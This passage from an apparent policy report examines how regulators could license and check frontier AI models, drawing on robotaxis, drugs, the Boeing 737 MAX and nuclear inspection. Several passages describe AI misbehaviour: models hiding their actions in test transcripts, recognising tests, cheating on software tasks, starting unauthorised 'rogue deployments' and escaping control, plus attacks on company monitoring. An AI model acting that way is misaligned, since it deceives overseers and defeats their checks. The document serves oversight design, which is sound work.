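Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant finding on deaths. Its cars have driven roughly the distance they would have to cover without a single death to show that they match the national rate. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city streets because it includes freeways and country roads.

Waymo has tried to fill the gap by reconstructing fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But people caused all of these crashes, so simulating them cannot reveal deaths from mistakes that only a machine would make, such as the Cruise car pulling over with a pedestrian underneath it.

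Critics also question how widely the comparison applies. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Waymo's cars did not use freeways during the IIHS study, and that 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen there. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars keep to city roads that Waymo has already mapped. Robotaxis also often drive empty, so there are fewer people in them to injure. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as crashes that caused injuries.

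A more basic objection is that the average driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The UN rules and the British law both refer to a careful driver. Nobody knows how many miles careful drivers cover, so nobody can calculate their crash rate directly. If it were half the average, they would have had 29 serious crashes and 512 crashes with injuries over Waymo's mileage. Waymo's actual counts are still 90% and 64% lower.

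There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers where they operate, at least for injuries. But it comes from miles driven after the cars were on the road. Waymo says the data do not establish whether its cars are "safe enough", and it relies on a safety case for each decision to release new software.

### No single human equivalent

A mile in a robotaxi usually replaces a mile that a person would have driven. But people use frontier models for many things they would not otherwise have done, so there is often no human record to compare with the model's.

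A regulator could compare a model's medical advice with a doctor's and its code with a programmer's, but each result would apply only to that use. The regulator would then have to combine the results, for example by deciding how many correct diagnoses make up for one disabled power station. No person or profession does everything a frontier model does, so the regulator couldn't get the answer from an existing accident rate.

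In the robotaxi data, crashes that injured pedestrians fell by 93%, and those that injured cyclists fell by 86%. Pedestrians never agreed to share the streets with robotaxis, but they already faced a greater danger from human drivers, so the change made them safer.

People who don't use a frontier model may gain nothing from it and still suffer the worst of its harm. Suppose each year a model's medical advice saves 1,000 of its users, while criminals use its help to kill 300 other people. A regulator that looked only at the net 700 lives saved would approve the model, although the 300 people killed had neither used it nor accepted the risk. Drug regulators seldom face this choice, because the patient who takes the drug usually gets both the benefit and the side effects.

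### Chosen and imposed risks

The engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure how much consent matters in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). He assumed that society had reached an acceptable balance of risk and benefit by trial and error, so he could infer what people accept from accident statistics. For each activity, he compared deaths per hour of exposure with a rough estimate of the benefit in money. He concluded that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing or smoking, as from those imposed on them, such as electricity supply. Acceptable risk also seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit would justify eight times the risk.

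Otway and Cohen reanalysed Starr's data in 1975 and found that the results depended heavily on his assumptions. Starr's method also assumes that people find any risk they live with acceptable, although they may not know about it or may have no alternative.

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The participants considered most of the current risks too high, which contradicts Starr's assumption that society had already found the right balance. They did accept more risk where they saw more benefit. They applied stricter standards to involuntary risks, and their standards also depended on how familiar a risk was, whether people could control it, and how much they dreaded it.

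Starr's factor of 1,000 is therefore too unreliable to write into a licence. But his critics do not dispute that people judge an imposed risk more harshly than one they choose, and a catastrophe caused by AI would be imposed on most of its victims, as well as unfamiliar and dreaded. Such a risk is therefore not acceptable just because it is smaller than the risk of driving, which most drivers choose to take. The popularity of chatbots does not show that the public accepts the risk of a catastrophe, just as the popularity of Vioxx did not show that patients accepted its risk of heart attacks.

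### Failures that happen all at once

Average rates also don't show how failures are distributed. Every car in a fleet runs the same software, so many cars can fail at once, whereas human drivers make their mistakes one at a time. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) links to a report that Waymo suspended its service in Atlanta because its cars had trouble with floods. Floods also trouble human drivers, but some of them will know another route.

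Suppose a million people use an AI model and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of being seriously harmed by it. If the failures are independent, about 100 people will be harmed each year, and rarely more than 130. If the harm instead comes from a single fault that affects everyone at once and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in any year, the average is still 100 people a year, but all million would be harmed in the same year, possibly after thousands of years with no harm.

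These two models would appear equally safe in a comparison of averages. Experience would not distinguish the second model from a perfectly safe one either. For a fault shared by all users, ten years without harm to a million users amount to only ten trials, not 10 million. By the rule of three, the yearly chance of the fault could still be as high as 30%. The Dutch reactor limits are stricter for large disasters than for the same number of separate deaths. A regulator with the same priority would need a separate limit for failures that can affect everyone together.

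### Marginal risk

Because the total risk is so hard to judge, many developers ask only about marginal risk, or how much a new model adds to a risk that already exists. The answer depends on the baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, list several: human performance, the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model. They found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred in some way to competitors' models. The table gives the clauses they quote, except that Anthropic's is from its newer policy:

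| Developer | Date of framework | How it uses marginal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | May justify going ahead partly by the risk that other developers' models already pose, if it explains the comparison |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | May lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones, but must stay more protective than the rival |
| Google | September 2025 | May protect a model less against theft if similar public models have weaker security |
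| Meta | February 2025 | Treats a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Considers what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Counts help beyond what public research and tools such as internet search provide |

In April, Google replaced its earlier framework with a new *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Meta has also issued a second version of its own framework, under which it picks a reference class of comparable models for each new model.

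Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the reasoning most fully. The company used to promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now argues that society cares about the total risk from all developers, and that if a careful company paused while the others continued, it could no longer do research on the most capable models and the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic's board and the trust that helps oversee the company must approve any decision to go ahead in which marginal risk plays a major part. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when the absolute risk is high. If it had clear evidence that it was well ahead of every competitor, it would delay development as long as necessary to make a strong case for safety.

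The reasoning is most convincing for open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a model adds very little risk if its abilities are already cheap and easy to get elsewhere. If anyone can download a model that provides instructions for making a certain poison, withholding a second model with the same knowledge protects almost nobody. But the paper adds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare new models with what is already available.

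Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can make the comparison well. A company rarely knows exactly what a rival's model can do or which safeguards protect it, and it has a commercial reason to think badly of those safeguards. Even a correct comparison may not justify weaker safeguards, because a second dangerous model can add to the risk. Dangerous health advice harms more people if two popular chatbots give it rather than one. Criminals may not know which model is most helpful, or may combine two models with different strengths. If each of two models has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2%.

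They also find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it reduce its safety measures because a competitor has killed more passengers. Their legal analogy is a worker who develops cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's operator could argue that its asbestos made no difference, but in some countries a court would hold all five operators liable.

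### The ratchet

If the baseline is the latest model on the market, each release raises it for the next. Suppose a regulator accepts any model that adds no more than 5% to the existing risk, and ten releases in a row each add exactly 5%. The risk is then

1.05^10 ≈ 1.63

times what it was at the start, a rise of about 63%, although every release passed the test. After 15 releases the risk would have more than doubled. The steps may also be too small to notice. If the developers' tests could not detect an increase of less than 10%, every one of the ten releases would appear to add nothing.

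*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that shifting baselines can let total risk rise undetected in this way. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that people may gradually come to see intolerable risks as normal. The effect resembles predicate drift in medical devices, but in frontier AI it can spread across the industry, because one company's release becomes the baseline for all the others.

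A fixed baseline limits how far risk can rise over successive releases. If the regulator allowed a total rise of 20% above the starting level, the first three releases would pass, with a total rise of 16%, and the fourth would fail at 22%. Anthropic already uses a fixed baseline for one danger. In defining when a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, it gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of the baseline.

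The disadvantage of comparing risk with the world of 2023 is that conditions have changed since then. A regulator using that standard could refuse a licence for a model that adds nothing to the danger from models anyone can already download. Defences may also have improved, so the same ability may now do less harm.

Anthropic relies on marginal risk because it cannot control its competitors, but a regulator can hold every developer in its jurisdiction to the same standard. It could keep a fixed baseline and make exceptions only for existing dangers it cannot control. If an open-weight model already provides instructions for a weapon, refusing to license a hosted model that gives the same instructions achieves little. But if the only other source is a licensed, hosted model, the regulator can order both developers to block them.

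## Who can check the developer's evidence

Whatever baseline a regulator chooses, the developer will supply most of the figures to compare with it. Drug companies also run their own trials, and Boeing tests its own aircraft, because nobody else has the product, the staff and the money. Regulators tolerate this because they have ways to catch a company that makes mistakes or lies.

The most useful of these is access to raw data. Suppose a developer puts a model through 10,000 simulated tasks and reports that it behaved well, although 100 of the transcripts show it hiding what it did. An official who sees only the report won't learn about those transcripts, but one who reads 300 transcripts chosen at random has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one of them. The official has to draw the sample from the complete log, because a developer that picks the 300 can leave out all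 the bad ones.

A regulator also needs the power to demand tests that the company would rather not run. The FDA has this power because it can refuse approval. Inspectors can then check that the records match what happened. Professional liability gives outside checkers something to lose, since investors can sue an accountant who signs false accounts. Penalties for concealment work only if they are large enough to deter it. The $2 million Cruise paid for incomplete crash reports hurt it far less than losing its permits did.

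### Who chooses the checker

| Checker | Employer | Who picks the checker | Usual access |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA drug reviewer | The agency | The agency | Data on individual patients, factories, trial sites |
| European notified body (devices) or technical service (vehicles) | An organisation that a government has designated | Usually the manufacturer | The manufacturer's files, audits, product tests |
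| US bank examiner | The agency | The agency | Books, systems and staff, often from a desk inside the bank |
| US resident nuclear inspector | The NRC | The NRC | The whole plant |

Industry fees pay for much of the work of all four. The important difference is that a European device maker that dislikes its reviewer can take its next product to another notified body, while a drug company can't switch reviewers.

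The French company PIP deceived a checker of this kind while filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, certified PIP's quality system and visited repeatedly, but it announced its visits, and PIP's staff hid the evidence beforehand. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, when hundreds of thousands of women already had the implants. A Paris appeal court held in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent. European law now requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years.

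Volkswagen deceived regulators with software that recognised the standard laboratory test and fully cleaned its diesel cars' exhaust only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions while driving, and Volkswagen confessed in 2015 after American regulators refused to approve its next models. Frontier models can also recognise tests, without being programmed to, so an AI regulator would need records of ordinary use as well as test results.

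Resident nuclear inspectors have the strongest position. NRC rules give them the same immediate access to the plant as regular employees and forbid staff to warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. The agency moves inspectors to another site after some years so they don't grow too close to the people they oversee. They can still miss things. In 2002, repair workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the coolant. Bank examiners may also see a problem and fail to act on it. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it collapsed in 2023.

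### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. Each aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Boeing had added MCAS so that the MAX would handle like older 737s.

The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of an airliner, so the law lets it authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve designs on its behalf. About 1,500 people on Boeing's payroll did this work, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 oversaw them. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents had perceived undue pressure, according to a 2020 report by a committee of the House of Representatives. The FAA delegated more of the work as the MAX programme went on, and eventually let Boeing approve the safety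 assessment that covered MCAS.

In the original design, the MCAS software could move the tailplane by at most 0.6 degrees, in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but that key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training did not. The FAA agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

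Boeing had also assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and respond within a few seconds. According to the House committee, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA. Boeing rated the failure hazardous at worst. If Boeing had rated it catastrophic, the FAA's single-failure rule would have prohibited a design that depended on one sensor.

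Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months or more. Boeing rewrote MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once each time the sensors indicate a problem. A law passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve each Boeing employee who acts on the agency's behalf, and it prohibits managers from interfering with those employees. The law also requires manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems, and it bars the FAA from delegating decisions on critical features until the agency has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will react. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and it agreed to pay $2.5 billion, about a tenth of it as a criminal fine. Only one of the two pilots stood trial, and a jury later acquitted him.

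Congress let the FAA keep delegating certification work to manufacturers because the agency could not do it all itself. The FAA's main failing over MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software, was that the officials judging it had an outdated description. The same could easily happen with a frontier model, which may change in the weeks before its release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that the version evaluators test may differ too much from the one the developer deploys. A licence should therefore require the developer to tell every evaluator about changes made after the tests.

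### What outsiders can see of frontier models

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, evaluators can question the model and read its answers, and sometimes its written reasoning. Grey-box access also lets them see some of the model's internal activity and train it further on their own data. White-box access lets them examine and alter all the internal activity. Further training matters because a model that fails to answer a dangerous question may still have the knowledge to answer it. Charnock and colleagues suggest white-box access where a decision to deploy depends on the results, as it would under any licence.

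Most evaluators get much less access, and only for a short time. The EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but AISI and the evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Evaluators can usually find only the obvious faults in that time. Even in its later, far more thorough investigation of Mythos 5, AISI could not see the training data.

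METR has probably had the widest access of any outside evaluator. It is funded by donations, and in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* it explains that it accepts no payment for its assessments, though companies give it free access to their models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning and unpublished information about how the companies used and monitored the models. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down.

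The companies had no approval rights over that report, but they could remove non-public information about themselves from it, and any of them could have left the pilot without the public knowing. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies influenced how hard it resisted these removals. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. An FDA reviewer, by contrast, doesn't need a drug company's goodwill to see the next set of trial data.

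OpenAI had more control over what METR (2026) published about GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Its communications and legal staff had to approve the text, and the company could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the work as "robust formal oversight". The evaluation also shows why raw data matter. METR estimates the length of the software tasks that a model completes half the time, where length is how long a task takes a person. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if the model's attempts to cheat counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. A regulator who received only one of those figures would have been badly misled about how uncertain it was.

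Evaluators sometimes disagree with developers. In May 2026, METR judged that the part on automated research in an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Because the review was voluntary, METR could not make Anthropic produce better evidence.

Government testers have a different problem with independence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff of the US government's testing centre, by then called CAISSI, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. If the White House can influence test results, a company with political allies may get an easier test, and outsiders would struggle to notice until the government publishes its framework for testing models.

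### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Evaluators also learn from a company's employees, who know which questions to ask. For its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR interviewed key staff. In autumn 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about how freely evaluators and employees can talk.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported on October 2 that some material might have gone to an outside safety organisation. A week later, OpenAI said the three had committed a "breach of trust". According to Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals were unrelated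 to raising safety concerns.

Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no further details. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak says talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter, the researchers said that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, and that they feared the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

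Both accounts could be partly true. Talking to METR may have been Korbak's job, and he may still have shared something he shouldn't have. OpenAI has not said publicly what information or rule was involved, so outsiders can't tell. The harm is that other employees may now tell evaluators less than the rules permit. OpenAI kept working with METR, though. By October 22, according to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

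A licensing law could remove much of this uncertainty by defining what staff may tell an authorised examiner and prohibiting retaliation. California's law protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to officials or to colleagues with authority to act, but private evaluators belong to neither group.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI invited staff from four organisations to become "embedded assessors". They can examine some internal models and training processes, but none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI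 replies that no standards exist yet for such arrangements, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the access. Nuclear inspectors have employee-level access by law, so their access doesn't depend on the operator's decision.

### Licensed auditors or resident examiners

According to Rep. Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act would have the government license and oversee independent verification organisations, and each very large developer would have to retain one for continuous assessment. The verifier would see unredacted material and judge whether the developer's safeguards achieve acceptable levels of risk reduction. Under the bill's reporting rules, a violation could cost a developer up to $1 million a day.

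Private auditors can hire quickly, pay well and specialise. But if developers choose and pay their auditors, the arrangement resembles the European system of notified bodies, with very few customers. An auditor with three equally large clients would lose a third of its income if one left after a critical report. The government could reduce this pressure by assigning auditors to developers, collecting the fees itself and requiring developers to change auditors every few years.

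The companies are already moving towards audits on their own terms. The six that signed the September accord have agreed to hire external auditors by December 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The pledge sets no date for the auditors to finish. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry body that would test models before release (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had proposed modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves under government supervision.

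Others want government employees to do the checking. An unsigned proposal from November 2026, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, would place teams of federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. They would have full access to facilities and models and would review safeguards while the models are being built. Federal agencies would first define hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires, as they do for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The proposal does not specify whether examiners could stop a release, and it describes penalties for concealment only for military and intelligence uses. Unless examiners could both stop the release of commercial models and penalize concealment, they might end up like the supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank, who listed problems that nobody then fixed.

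Resident examiners would have the best chance of hearing about a late change like the one to MCAS, but they could also become friendly with the company or take orders from politicians. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes starting with government examiners and letting accredited private verifiers assist them only once the market for verifiers is robust enough to resist capture by the companies (ARI 2026). That order seems sensible, since a government that has never examined a developer would find it hard to tell a good auditor from a bad one.

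### Expertise and pace

A common objection to all these schemes is that no regulator can keep up. Developers employ many of the people who best understand frontier models, and they replace the models every few months. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) accepts that companies hold much of the relevant expertise. The field is also small, and people move around within it. Among the paper's contributors, one writer has gone to Anthropic, one adviser to OpenAI, and another writer to the California office that receives developers' incident reports.

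Governments can reply that a checker needs fewer people than a developer does. In March 2026, METR reported that one staff member had found several new weaknesses in three weeks of attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems. A checker with enough money can also hire experts. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, and its *Careers* page advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs". If a regulator stationed 40 examiners at each large developer, and each examiner cost $1 million a year, the cost per developer would be $40 million a year. That is 4% of the $1 billion in research spending at which Ball and Ramakrishnan would start regulating a company. The developers could pay it as a licence fee.

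A regulator can secure access and time even more easily, because it can make both a condition of the licence. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency accepted deadlines for its reviews. It hired more reviewers and roughly halved its approval times within a decade. Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than others, although the FDA disputed their data. An AI regulator should be able to pause its deadline when a developer changes the model or delivers evidence late.

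If the developer's own researchers can't explain why a model misbehaves, well-paid examiners probably can't either. They can still establish that the explanation is missing and refuse a licence that depends on it. Examiners would also hold valuable secrets, so they would need good security. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key to public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

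### The least a regulator would need

| Basis for a licence | What the regulator must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Staged trials, as for drugs | Agree the tests beforehand, reanalyse the full results, and halt release between stages |
| Equivalence or a change plan, as for devices | Keep the reference model available, hold secret test questions, and rerun the comparison within days |
| A safety case, as for automated vehicles | Employ people to attack the argument, with access to staff, logs and the model's internals |
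| A numerical limit, as for aircraft and reactors | Rebuild the risk calculation with its own experts and intelligence on likely attackers, and replace the developer's assumptions |
| Published frameworks and incident reports | Compare public statements with internal records, and punish false ones |
| A quantitative guarantee | Check the world model and the specification as well as the proof |
| A licence for the developer | Keep examiners on site who can follow training, security and internal use |

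Published frameworks need the smallest staff, perhaps a few dozen investigators with legal powers. Once the tests exist, a change plan needs fewer experts than a safety case, but it needs them all year round. A numerical limit requires some of the scarcest expertise. Comparing the developer's figure with the limit is easy, but a regulator that can't recalculate that figure has to take it on trust.
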